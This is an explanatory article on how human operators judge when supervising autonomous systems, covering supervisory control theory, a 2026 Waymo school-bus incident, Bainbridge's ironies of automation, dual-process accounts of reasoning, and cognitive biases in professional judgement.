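# Human operator judgement under uncertainty when supervising autonomous systems

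## What does a person who supervises an autonomous system have to judge?

Machines fly airliners for most of a journey, balance power grids, drive taxis with nobody on board, read medical scans and write software, but a person usually remains responsible for the result. Researchers call this person the operator, whether or not they work at a control desk, and call the work supervisory control. The machine does the task, while the operator sets its goals, monitors it and intervenes when needed. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people and equipment fit together, have examined such work since the 1960s, and much of their research is about judgement. The operator has to decide whether the machine is right, often quickly and on incomplete evidence, and can do harm by intervening needlessly or waiting too long.

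### Supervisory control and its four judgements

The term "supervisory control" comes from an analogy with a manager who gives staff general directions, leaves them to work out the detailed actions, and receives summaries of the results. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a report for the US National Research Council, gave the term a strict and a broad sense. In the strict sense, the computer runs the task itself, using sensor feedback to adjust its actions, and people only set the starting conditions, make occasional adjustments and receive information. The broad sense also covers a computer that only condenses data into a display, or that turns a command into detailed movements without checking the results. The two can look identical to the operator, who sees and acts only through the computer.

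The supervisor works in a cycle, which Sheridan and Hennessy divide into five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the experience. In *Automation*, Sheridan counts diagnosis as a separate step between monitoring and intervening. In the middle of the cycle, where things go wrong, the supervisor faces four recurring questions.

1. Is something wrong? Readings wander in normal running too, so the operator must tell a fault from ordinary variation.
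2. What is wrong? A falling pressure reading may mean a leak or a broken gauge.
3. Should I intervene? An operator who is sure of a fault may still do best to leave the machine alone, if it copes with that fault better than a person would.
4. How do I take over? The choices include steering by hand, shutting down, or giving the machine a new instruction.

The order of these judgements can change. An operator may stop the process before finding the cause if stopping causes little disruption. Operators make some of these judgements immediately, but others take effortful reasoning.

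### A stopped bus in Austin

At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty driverless car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, came the other way. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes what happened next. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three other cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by before the agent answered "No". The Waymo car then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and nobody crashed.

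The agent did only a small part of the operator's job. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that agents do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. They answer requests from the cars, whose software can use or reject the advice. In February 2026 about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. The car's software therefore makes the first judgement, which is whether something is wrong. If the car had driven past the bus without sending a question, no agent would have been watching.

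Even so, a yes-or-no question left the agent exposed to four different kinds of uncertainty.

The most obvious judgement was about the state of the world, namely whether this was a school bus and whether its signals were on. The agent had to decide this remotely, from what the car transmitted. Four vehicles had passed the bus before the agent answered. If the agent saw them, they were misleading evidence that nobody needed to stop.

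The supervisor must also judge the state of the machine, including what it has sensed, what it is doing and what it will do next. Here, the agent had to judge whether the picture was current and whether the car would move off as soon as the answer arrived. Sheridan and Hennessy regarded this uncertainty as built into the work, since a supervisor of a complex, partly independent system cannot be aware of everything happening in it. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 inquiry by Senator Edward J. Markey's office into seven driverless-vehicle companies, raised the possibility that a slow connection had given the agent outdated information. Waymo puts the median one-way delay for its US centres at about 150 milliseconds. A delay that short seems unlikely to have misled the agent about a stationary bus, though some delays could be much longer than the median.

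A supervisor has to judge the limits of a system's competence separately from whether it is working properly, because a machine in perfect working order can still handle some cases badly. The agent could tell from the car's question that the system was uncertain, but not how uncertain. Austin's school district had reported several Waymo cars passing stopped buses since the school year began, and in December 2025 Waymo had notified the regulator of a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles. The agent also had to guess what the car would do with a bad answer. All seven companies assured Markey's office that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but the office cited the Austin case as a reason for doubt. An agent who believes the car will ignore bad advice has less reason to double-check an answer. As Sheridan and Hennessy observed, what operators do depends on how trustworthy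 they think the system is, and that may differ from how trustworthy it is.

Finally, the agent had to judge whether they were competent to answer, which depended on reading the image correctly and knowing what Texas law requires of drivers who approach a stopped school bus. Markey's office found that half of Waymo's agents work overseas and need a local driving licence, not an American one. This agent was in Michigan, so the lack of an American licence probably does not explain the answer. Operators who doubt themselves can ask a colleague or leave the car standing while they look again, but neither helps if the camera is faulty.

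Investigators have not yet established why the agent answered "No". The wider problem also persists. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported in November that the US road-safety regulator had opened another inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles.

### Which parts of the task the machine takes over

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed in 2000 that a machine can take over any of four stages of a task: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each stage can be automated to a greater or lesser extent. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, use alarms as an example. A master alarm signals only that something is wrong, while a more advanced one identifies the critical situation. Both support analysis, the second more fully. A system that also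 recommends a response supports the deciding stage too. The overall extent of such help, called the degree of automation, affects how well people perform both in normal operation and after a failure.

In Austin the car gathered information with its own sensors, chose its manoeuvre and carried it out. It referred one part of the analysis, identifying the bus and its signals, to a person, whose answer determined what the car did next. A person can therefore do a very small share of a task and still determine its outcome.

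At the deciding and acting stages, the operator's task depends heavily on whether they must approve each action before the system takes it, or can only veto actions the system decides on and takes by itself. MITRE, an American research organisation, describes both arrangements in aviation. If the operator is distracted, a system that needs approval waits, which causes delay, but a system subject only to a veto goes ahead even when it is wrong. To use a veto, the operator must also notice the problem unprompted and in time. A request for approval brings the case to the operator's attention, but it doesn't guarantee that the operator examines it, and someone who approves hundreds of sound proposals may come to approve them by habit.

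Driverless-vehicle companies mix these forms. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, told a senator that the trucking company's remote specialists supply human context when a truck requests it. May Mobility's letter to the same senator describes something closer to approval. The vehicle proposes a driving choice outside its pre-approved behaviour, an agent can approve it, and the onboard system must then validate the agent's suggestion before acting. The agent and the onboard system check each other, which helps only if neither check becomes less rigorous because the other exists.

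### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how automation affects the people who supervise it. Bainbridge wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck, and used "irony" to mean an outcome directly opposite to the one people would expect.

Designers who think people are unreliable automate as much as they can. The operator is left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary set that people may or may not do well. Broadly, the operator must monitor the automation and, when it fails, take over or call someone who can.

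Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced process operator brings a plant to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. After a long period of only watching, the expert may perform like the novice. The operator then has to wait to see what each action does, and cannot easily tell whether an odd response comes from a fault in the plant or a misjudged action.

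Diagnosis requires knowledge, which also fades. People readily recall what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. They retain little from classroom teaching without practice. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. Aurora's workforce is a present-day parallel, since Interiano mentions that the company has retrained some of its former vehicle operators as remote specialists.

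An operator who was not in control also lacks a current picture of the process. Someone running a plant by hand keeps in mind not only readings but also predictions and partly made decisions, which take time to build up. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who takes over in response to an alarm does not have that time to prepare.

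People cannot pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens, so designers add alarms, and then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Automation can also hide a developing fault. For example, a controller that compensates for a slow leak keeps the readings normal until it can no longer compensate. If the owners installed a computer because it decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, the operator cannot check each decision as the computer makes it. The operator can judge only whether the decisions look acceptable, using the same judgement that the owners thought inadequate, and Bainbridge called this an impossible task.

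Automation takes away the easy, frequent work that kept operators in practice and leaves them the rare, hard cases, which occur when something has already gone wrong and require more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training.

Bainbridge's argument is strong, but parts of it depend on circumstances. The claim that people cannot check decisions they could not make themselves is too broad, because checking can be much easier than deciding. Someone who could not dispatch a fleet of taxis can still see that one of them is about to pass a school bus. Skills also need not fade if the work provides practice, and Bainbridge granted that operators who deal with alarms all day get plenty. Remote agents may be in that position, but outsiders cannot tell because all seven companies declined to tell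 Markey's office how often their agents intervene.

The supervisor does not always need to take over. Bainbridge recommended automatic shut-down wherever that is simple and cheap, and according to Interiano, Aurora's trucks make a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway, if no specialist responds. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent option. A safe stop also does not protect against a specialist who responds promptly but gives the wrong answer.

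The usual remedies of training, procedures, design and more automation may have ironies of their own. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) apply Bainbridge's term to their own discipline and its reliance on these remedies.

### Situation awareness and two kinds of error

The running mental picture that Bainbridge's manual operators kept is close to what researchers now call situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. IEEE's *Situational Awareness* traces the formal definition to a 1995 paper by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley. For example, a driver with situation awareness sees flashing red lights, understands that children are boarding a bus, and expects one of them to run across the road. Each part can fail separately, so a driver may see the lights but not know what they mean.

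Operators who rely on a machine instead of their own assessment of the situation can make two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a control-room operator overlooks a rising tank level because no alarm has sounded. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation, either despite contrary evidence or without checking. For example, a pilot might treat the wings for ice because a decision aid indicates wing icing, even though the feel of the controls points to ice on the tail.

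Manzey and colleagues describe three ways commission errors can arise. Some operators never check the other evidence, or check only part of it. Some see that it conflicts with the machine's advice and side with the machine anyway. Others look at the conflicting evidence without taking it in. Clearer evidence can help only the operators who consult it. In the Austin case, by contrast, the machine had stopped correctly and then followed a person's wrong answer.

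## How do fast and slow thinking combine in an operator's judgement?

Psychologists often use dual-process theory, which divides thinking into two kinds, to explain why operators accept a machine's wrong advice. Fast thinking produces an answer automatically and with little effort. Slow thinking works the answer out and relies on working memory, the limited store of information people hold in mind while using it. Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) popularized the names System 1 for fast thinking and System 2 for slow thinking.

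Power-grid control rooms are a good test case. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) explains that when a line carries too much power, operators can reconnect lines to reroute the power, change power stations' output, cut consumption by a few per cent, or use batteries. They mostly search for a remedy by hand, guided by experience, and check it in a simulator before acting.

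Suppose one of these operators also has a software assistant. A line is running at 110% of its limit, and automatic protection will disconnect it in ten minutes. The assistant proposes switching at a nearby substation to move some of the power onto a parallel line. The operator has seen this remedy work many times, but today a third line is out for maintenance, so the extra power would overload the parallel line too. The operator should reject the proposal, but theories differ on how people reach that answer.

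### What defines the two kinds of thinking

Older accounts tended to describe fast and slow thinking through long lists of opposites. They called fast thinking unconscious, associative and prone to bias (systematic departure from a standard such as probability theory), and slow thinking conscious, rule-based and correct. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, cut these lists down to a few defining features. Fast thinking is autonomous, meaning that it runs whenever its trigger appears, and it makes very little demand on working memory. Slow thinking depends on working memory and allows "cognitive decoupling", or keeping an imagined situation separate from the real one. The grid operator does this when asking what would happen to the parallel line if the switching went ahead.

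The other features on the lists, including speed, are typical of each kind of thinking but don't define it. Slow thinking can produce a quick answer if it is done casually. Fast thinking can be right, especially where practice has taught someone to respond to reliable cues. Slow thinking can also go wrong, for example if the operator reasons carefully from an out-of-date diagram of the grid.

Fast thinking is also a mixed category that covers emotional reactions, inborn responses and skills practised until they become automatic. Evans and Stanovich therefore gave up the label "System 1", which suggests a single mechanism, and went back to "Type 1" and "Type 2". An experienced operator's instant recognition of a familiar overload is one of these practised skills.

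### Correction, parallel running or competition

Evans and Stanovich agree with Kahneman that fast thinking supplies a default answer, which slow thinking may or may not correct. In the control room, that default is "accept". The operator thinks further only if the problem seems hard or new enough, and matters enough, to be worth the effort. People who are confident in a first answer also spend less time rethinking it, and Evans and Stanovich note that this holds even on tasks where confidence is unrelated to accuracy. An operator who has seen the switching work a hundred times may therefore be less inclined to check it, even when it fails.

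The psychologist Steven Sloman proposed in 1996 that both kinds of thinking start together and that people settle any conflict between them afterwards. On this account, the operator feels inclined to accept and, at the same moment, begins to trace where the power would go. That would make conflicts easy to notice, but Evans and Stanovich object that the operator would have to wait for the slow answer before comparing it with the fast one. The operator would also use working memory on every routine alert, including the many for which the first answer is fine.

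De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, rejects the parallel account for similar reasons, but also finds a circularity in common versions of the correction account. If slow thinking starts because the fast answer conflicts with the slow one, the person must already have worked out the slow one. De Neys's solution is to let fast thinking produce several answers, including the one that theorists used to reserve for slow thinking. Each has a strength between 0 and 1, and the person's uncertainty depends on how close the two strongest are:

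U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

Here I₁ and I₂ are the strengths of the two intuitions and U is the uncertainty. Slow thinking begins when U rises above a threshold and stops when U falls below it.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the control room operator's threshold for deliberation is 0.7. On an ordinary day, "accept" has a strength of 0.9 and "reject" a strength of 0.2, so U is 0.3 and the operator accepts without further thought. Today the operator remembers the maintenance notice, which raises "reject" to 0.7. U rises to 0.8, so the operator starts to deliberate and runs the simulator. The simulated overload on the parallel line lowers "accept" to 0.2 and raises "reject" to 0.9. U drops back to 0.3, so the operator stops deliberating and rejects the proposal. In this model, the operator would not have started to deliberate without remembering the notice.

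De Neys presents the formula as a first sketch, and it has obvious gaps. For example, two weak intuitions of 0.1 produce the same uncertainty as two strong ones of 0.9. One remedy De Neys considers is to multiply U by both strengths, so that conflicts between strong intuitions count for more. But someone facing a completely unfamiliar fault has no intuitions, so the multiplied formula gives an uncertainty of zero and implies that they would never start to think. The original formula sensibly gives the maximum of 1 in this case.

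The correction and competition accounts differ less than they first appear to. De Neys acknowledges that monitoring uncertainty serves much the same function as the feeling of rightness, and a person can feel unsure of a first answer without having worked out a second. The circularity therefore affects only those versions in which slow thinking must detect the conflict. The accounts still differ on where right answers come from when a tempting wrong answer is also available. On the correction account, operators who reject the bad switching plan should first have been inclined to accept it, whereas De Neys expects that many of them were inclined to reject it from the start.

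### The two-response experiments

Psychologists can test how fast and slow thinking combine by asking people the same question twice, first under pressure and then at leisure. *Fast logic?* (Bago and De Neys, 2017) reports four such experiments with 419 people recruited online. One kind of problem described an event attended by 995 computer technicians and five boxers, and asked whether an attendee described as "strong" was more likely to be a boxer or a technician. The stereotype suggests a boxer, but the base rate, which is how common each group is at the event, strongly favours a technician. The other kind of problem asked whether a conclusion followed logically, and included believable conclusions that did not follow and unbelievable ones that did.

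Participants gave the first answer that came to mind, then saw the problem again and could take as long as they liked. To keep slow thinking out of the first answer, Bago and De Neys tightened the conditions from one experiment to the next. The first experiment relied on instructions alone. The second set a limit of three seconds, roughly the time another group had needed just to read a problem and click on an answer. In the third, people had to remember a pattern of four dots while giving their first answer. The fourth combined the time limit with the dots, which people had to remember until they had given their final answer.

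Bago and De Neys then sorted the answers to the problems in which the tempting answer was wrong. The averages over the four experiments were as follows.

| First answer, then final answer | Base-rate problems | Logic problems |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then wrong | 56.7% | 48.1% |
| Wrong, then right | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Right, then right | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| Right, then wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% |

When the final answer was right, the first answer had usually been right too, in 74.8% of such cases for the base-rate problems and 87.6% for the logic problems. People corrected only about 15% of their wrong first answers to the base-rate problems and about 11% of those to the logic problems. These results count against the idea that people typically reach the right answer by correcting a wrong one. They are quite consistent with the correction account's other claim, that most people who start wrong stay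 wrong.

Each problem had only two possible answers, so some of the correct first answers could have been lucky guesses. Bago and De Neys found that people gave these answers quickly and with high confidence, which is not how people usually guess. A harder objection is that some participants may have done a little slow thinking within three seconds. De Neys concedes that no experiment can exclude this, because dual-process theory does not specify when fast thinking ends.

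Extra time to think can help. *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?* (2022) compared several techniques and found that people made slightly more errors in their first answers, given under time pressure, than in their final answers. But the final answers were no more accurate than a control group's, and in one version of the experiment they were less accurate.

Researchers also disagree about why people can reach right answers quickly. De Neys attributes this to practice, but admits that there is little direct evidence. On his account, adults learned about ratios at school and have used them ever since, so the principle now comes to mind unprompted. *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?* (2025) examines a rival explanation, in which people respond to surface features of a problem that happen to go with the right answer. Findings from 2025 are mixed.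 *Exploring Logical Intuition in Base-Rate Problems Using the Instructional Manipulation Paradigm* supports genuine logical intuition. *Conflict detection with invalid inferences* gives reasons for scepticism, citing experiments in which people with less working memory to spare were worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones, even when they only had to say how much they liked each argument. Slow thinking may therefore have helped with a judgement that looked intuitive.

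In a control room, an operator's quick "no" might come from a practised understanding of how power redistributes itself, or it might be a reaction to the red maintenance tag on the display. Both give the right answer when the tag is there, but only the understanding helps if a colleague has forgotten to enter it.

The participants in these experiments were not supervising machines, and the puzzles needed only school mathematics. The results show that people can reach the right answer intuitively, before deliberating, when they already know the principle behind it. A new grid operator who has not yet learned how an outage changes power flows cannot have that intuition.

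### Are there really two kinds of thinking?

Some psychologists think the distinction between fast and slow thinking is a mistake. Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul argued in 2009 that the supposed features of each kind do not reliably occur together, and that there is therefore little reason to speak of two systems. David Melnikoff and John Bargh made a similar case in 2018, arguing that consciousness, intention, efficiency and controllability occur in all sorts of combinations in mental processes. Skilled driving, for example, is intentional but takes little effort. A grid operator's practised scan of the displays is much the same.

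Evans and Stanovich accept the observation but deny that it refutes their theory. They argue that a theory needs only one feature that reliably separates the two kinds of thinking, and that the others can vary. They also point out that time pressure and memory tasks make people both worse at logic and more inclined to accept conclusions they find believable, rather than just making their errors more random. One would expect this pattern if the constraints disabled one process and left another running. Brain imaging and correlations with intelligence also support this view.

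The reply deals with the complaint about clusters, but it leaves the theory with weaker claims than its popular versions. If speed is not a defining feature, nobody can tell from an operator's quick response which kind of thinking produced it. The definition also relies heavily on working memory, and Conway-Smith and West (2023) dispute that part too in *Clarifying System 1 & 2 through the Common Model of Cognition*. They start from a widely shared computer model of the mind in which even an automatic habit responds to the contents of working memory. Both kinds of thinking then need working memory, and the features form a spectrum. Some of this disagreement is about words, since Evans and Stanovich mean a heavy load on a scarce resource, not any use of it. But a load can be more or less heavy, so their distinction is still a matter of degree, as the critics argue.

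Hayes, Stephens and Dunn (2023), in *Unifying theories of reasoning and decision making*, go further and see little reason to keep the distinction between fast and slow thinking. They would treat reasoning as a single process that weighs several cues. The debate continued in 2026, when *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes* described proposals that the two kinds differ only in such things as how much they involve working memory. Operators don't need the debate settled, because even if the difference is only one of degree, a judgement that relies heavily on working memory should suffer more when the operator is busy.

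### Models built from operators' own work

Engineers and psychologists who studied people at work developed their models largely independently of this debate. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied technicians and plant operators, distinguished three levels of behaviour in an influential 1983 paper.

Skill-based behaviour is smooth, practised action that needs little conscious attention, such as moving through the control-room displays. In rule-based behaviour, the operator recognises a familiar sign and applies a stored rule, such as switching at a particular substation when a particular line overloads. When no rule fits, the operator has to use knowledge-based behaviour, which means setting a goal and reasoning from a mental model of how the system works, for example by tracing where the power will go while the third line is out of service.

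Skill-based behaviour corresponds roughly to fast thinking and knowledge-based behaviour to slow thinking. Rule-based behaviour can be either, because a beginner may follow a written procedure step by step while an expert applies the same rule without noticing. Evans and Stanovich count applying a rule as fast thinking once the person has practised it enough.

Rasmussen's middle level also describes the danger in the grid example more exactly than "fast thinking" does. The operator's rule is a good one, and the line overload that triggers it looks the same as ever, but a condition that isn't part of the rule has changed. To reject the proposal, the operator has to notice that the familiar problem has become unfamiliar and move up to the knowledge-based level. An assistant that learned from past remedies could miss the same change, and its agreement with the operator would then be weak evidence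 that both are right.

In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein interviewed experienced fire commanders about difficult incidents. They seldom described comparing options. Usually they had recognised the kind of fire, and that had brought a suitable action to mind. In Klein's recognition-primed decision model, an expert who recognises a situation also knows which cues matter, what to expect next, which goals are realistic and what usually works. If there is time, the expert then tests the action by mental simulation, imagining it being carried out and looking for problems. If the action seems good enough, the expert uses it. If it doesn't, the expert tries to modify it, and moves on to another only if no change would fix it.

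A grid operator working in this way would recognise the overload, think of the usual switching and picture the power moving onto the parallel line. With the third line missing, that option fails. The operator might then consider starting a power station elsewhere, but Marot and colleagues note that this can take a few hours, so it also fails when the limit is ten minutes. Discharging a battery might work.

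In Klein's model, fast recognition comes first and slow simulation follows. Grid operators can hand part of the simulation to a computer, which relieves working memory but does not replace judgement. Marot and colleagues explain that the usual tools assess the grid at a single moment, so the operator still has to imagine how well a remedy will work over the following hours, since one that works at four in the afternoon may fail at the evening peak.

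Klein's commanders thought of the action themselves by recognising the situation, and so they also knew what to expect. An operator who receives a machine's proposal gets the action without the expectations. If they read the proposal before forming their own view of the situation, they may have no expectations for events to contradict. Klein's evidence is also limited because it consists largely of what experts remembered afterwards. De Neys notes that people often have little insight into their own intuitions, so the commanders may have described their simulations more reliably than the recognition that came before them.

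### What starts slow thinking, and what prevents it

The models suggest that operators begin to reason when no answer comes to mind, when the first answer feels doubtful, or when events contradict what they expected. The last of these prompts may be the clearest, but it can come late. If the operator expects the parallel line to carry 90% of its limit after the switching and it shows 115%, the mistake is obvious, but only after it has been made. Before the switching, catching the mistake depends on whether the operator thinks of the maintenance outage. A colleague's question could bring it to mind, as could cognitive forcing, a procedure that makes people reason for themselves before they accept a machine's answer.

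Even an operator who stops to think may not test the proposal. *Defining deliberation for dual-process models of reasoning* identifies four functions of slow thinking: controlling a response, generating a new one, justifying one, and regulation. Only some of these would expose the bad switching plan. An uneasy operator might spend two minutes finding reasons why the assistant is probably right, and would come away more confident. Evans and Stanovich describe something similar in a well-known logic puzzle, where people who pick the wrong cards because of a superficial match defend their choice in logical terms.

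Time pressure cuts this process short. De Neys cites a large 2020 study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll, in which constraints on thinking lowered accuracy across a wide range of classic reasoning problems from 62% to 52%. This modest drop fits the finding that many right answers are the first ones people think of. Accuracy would probably drop more in a control room, because a puzzle puts all the facts on one screen, whereas the grid operator has to recall the outage, find the right display, run a simulation and think ahead to the evening.

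Workload impairs judgement by taking up working memory. An operator dealing with three other alarms and a telephone call has less room to keep the missing line in mind while imagining the new flows. Marot and colleagues say that beginners are especially vulnerable. Beginners still need slow thinking for situations that an expert handles by recognition, and they can concentrate so hard on one problem that they miss new information. Experts have spare capacity, but may be too confident to notice that a case is unusual.

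Busy people also have a reason to stop thinking early, because attention spent on one alarm is not available for another. De Neys suggests that people take this into account and may drop a problem before they have resolved it. This can be sensible when several lines are in trouble, since an operator who analysed the first proposal perfectly might lose the rest of the grid.

Pressure may not remove the doubt. De Neys reviews experiments in which people who gave the tempting wrong answer were slower and less confident than on similar problems where the tempting answer was correct. This often held even when they were short of time or had to remember something else. Some studies did not find the effect. If it also occurs in control rooms, a hurried operator may sense that a proposal is wrong without being able to say why. With eight of the ten minutes left, that unease is reason enough to run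 the simulator before switching.

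## When can an operator's quick judgement be trusted?

An operator's sense that something is wrong is useful only if it comes more often when something is wrong than when nothing is. Psychologists have long disagreed about how far to trust such quick judgements. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people make predictable errors. Gary Klein studied professionals who chose well under pressure, and Gerd Gigerenzer argued that simple rules can beat elaborate calculation. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein settled most of their differences and concluded that quick judgement deserves trust where a person has had the chance to learn reliable signs. Many operators have had that chance with the process they oversee, but far fewer have had it with failures of the machine that runs it.

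### Four predictable errors

Tversky and Kahneman (1974) proposed in *Judgment under Uncertainty* that people estimate probabilities with heuristics, rules of thumb that replace a hard judgement with an easier one. They thought these rules were quite useful in general, but showed that each leads to its own kind of bias.

One rule of thumb behind quick judgements is representativeness, or judging how likely something is to belong to a category by how closely it resembles a typical member. In one experiment, people read short personality sketches and estimated the chance that each described an engineer. Some were told that the sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others that the group had 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. By probability theory, the odds that any given sketch described an engineer should have been more than five times as high for the people told there were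 70 engineers, but the two sets of answers were nearly identical. One sketch, of a man called Dick, was written to contain no clues about his job. People put the chance that he was an engineer at 50%, whichever group they had been told about. Without a sketch, they correctly answered 70% or 30%.

An operator would make the same mistake by diagnosing a pump failure because the readings look like the textbook case, even though pumps at that plant rarely fail. But there is little evidence that working operators do this. *Cognitive biases in nursing students' clinical decision-making* found that representativeness was the most common bias in realistic simulations, accounting for 40 of the 166 instances of bias that observers spotted (24%). However, the participants were students, and this share doesn't show how inaccurate their judgements were. Kahneman and Klein cite a professional example,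 baseball scouts who gave too much weight to a player's appearance. This makes the bias plausible in control rooms but doesn't show how large it is there.

Availability means judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to estimate how many committees of a given size could be formed from ten people. The median estimate was 70 for committees of two and 20 for committees of eight. The right answer is 45 for both, because choosing eight members is the same as choosing two people to leave out. Small committees are easier to imagine, so people thought there were more of them. Operators may likewise overestimate the likelihood of faults they can easily picture and neglect others.

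The effect occurs in professionals at work. The physician Dan Ly analysed 416,720 visits by patients with shortness of breath to 7,370 emergency doctors in American veterans' hospitals. According to HealthDay (2021), the doctors tested for a blood clot in the lung in about 9% of visits. *Physicians likelier to test for conditions already seen in recent patients* (Medical Xpress, 2021) reports that testing rose by about 15% in the ten days after a doctor had seen a patient with such a clot. If that increase is relative to the average rate, it amounts to roughly one extra test for every 75 visits. The effect is small, and some of the extra tests may have been sensible, since a recent case can remind a doctor of a diagnosis they had been neglecting.

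Experiments with written cases have found larger effects. In *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, doctors saw a case of one disease and later diagnosed cases of other diseases that resembled it. Doctors who had not studied how the similar diseases differ wrongly repeated the earlier diagnosis twice as often as those who had. Field evidence is sparse. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, a review of emergency care outside hospitals, found only two studies that reported on availability bias, and one of them ranked it the least common of four main biases.

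Anchoring is keeping an estimate too close to a starting value, even an irrelevant one. Tversky and Kahneman described an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

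Tversky and Kahneman thought that anchoring also makes people underestimate how often complex systems fail. People start from the chance that a single part will fail and adjust too little for the number of parts. Suppose a machine has 100 essential parts, and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing during a shift. The chance that at least one fails is nearly 10%.

Of the four biases, anchoring has the best evidence from people doing their jobs. Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, examined 108,019 emergency visits by patients with heart failure who were short of breath. A nurse recorded the reason for each visit before the doctor saw the patient. After adjustment for differences between patients, doctors tested for a lung clot on 8.8% of visits when the nurse's note mentioned heart failure and 13.4% when it didn't.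 When the note mentioned heart failure, the tests they did order also came about 15 minutes later. Yet clots were found within 30 days about equally often in both groups, in 1.2% and 1.1% of cases.

Ly and colleagues acknowledge other explanations. Patients who attributed their symptoms to their heart may have told the doctor so directly, and the nurses may have known things that the records omit. The result still matters for supervision, because an operator who receives a preliminary diagnosis from a machine is in much the same position as a doctor reading the nurse's note.

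Pilots anchor on weather forecasts. In an online experiment, 201 pilots, ranging from students to holders of airline licences, read a forecast and then estimated the height of the clouds from a simulated cockpit view. The clouds were at 2,500 feet. The pilots' average estimate was about 2,470 feet after a good forecast and 1,760 feet after a poor one. Because the poor forecast made them too pessimistic, this experiment gives more reason to worry about needless diversions than about flights into cloud. Pilots with more than 1,000 hours of experience were no less affected than the others.

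Not every study finds anchoring. *Cognitive Biases and Heuristics in Surgical Settings*, a systematic review, describes a survey of 73 surgeons in which a planted piece of information made no significant difference to their decisions. A survey of that size could miss a modest effect.

The fourth error, overconfidence, is being more certain than one's accuracy justifies. Researchers can measure it by asking people for a range they are 98% sure contains an unknown quantity, such as a share index on a given day. If people judged their own knowledge correctly, the true value would fall outside the range 2% of the time. In most of the studies that Tversky and Kahneman reviewed, it fell outside about 30% of the time. Both sophisticated and naive judges made this error.

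It is uncertain whether operators are that overconfident. *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals' Decision-Making* lists four empirical studies of overconfidence in management and five in finance, but neither field is much like running a power grid. The surgical review found that overconfidence was the bias people identified most often in cases with complications. However, knowing that an operation went badly can make the surgeon's earlier confidence look less reasonable than it was. The pilots in the forecast experiment offer a small clue, because they were about as confident after the poor forecast, when their estimates were far off, as after the good one.

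### Experts who choose without comparing options

Klein's case for intuition begins with his study of fire commanders, which led to the recognition-primed decision model. He had expected the commanders to weigh two options, but they seldom compared options. A study of nurses gives stronger evidence, because blood tests could confirm their judgements. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter reported in 1993 that nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could recognise babies who were developing life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they knew. The researchers went through particular incidents with them and identified a range of signs, some of which were not yet in the medical or nursing literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, which became the basis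 of a training programme.

Tversky and Kahneman's heuristics would not easily explain this skill. A nurse who judged the babies by how much they resembled typical infected patients, most of them adults, would have got some of the signs backwards. But because the study started from memorable incidents, it can't show how often the nurses wrongly suspected an infection, and false suspicions also matter for a supervisor.

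The two research traditions also measured success differently. Field researchers usually identify experts by their reputation among colleagues and a history of good outcomes, and compare other professionals with the best in the field. Researchers in the Tversky and Kahneman tradition often compare professionals with a formula that makes the best possible use of the same information. An experienced clinician can therefore do better than a novice but worse than a formula. In 2000 Grove and colleagues pooled 136 comparisons between professional judgement and mechanical prediction, mostly from psychology and medicine. The mechanical method did better in 63, the two did about equally well in 65, and the professionals did better in only eight.

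### When a simple rule beats a calculation

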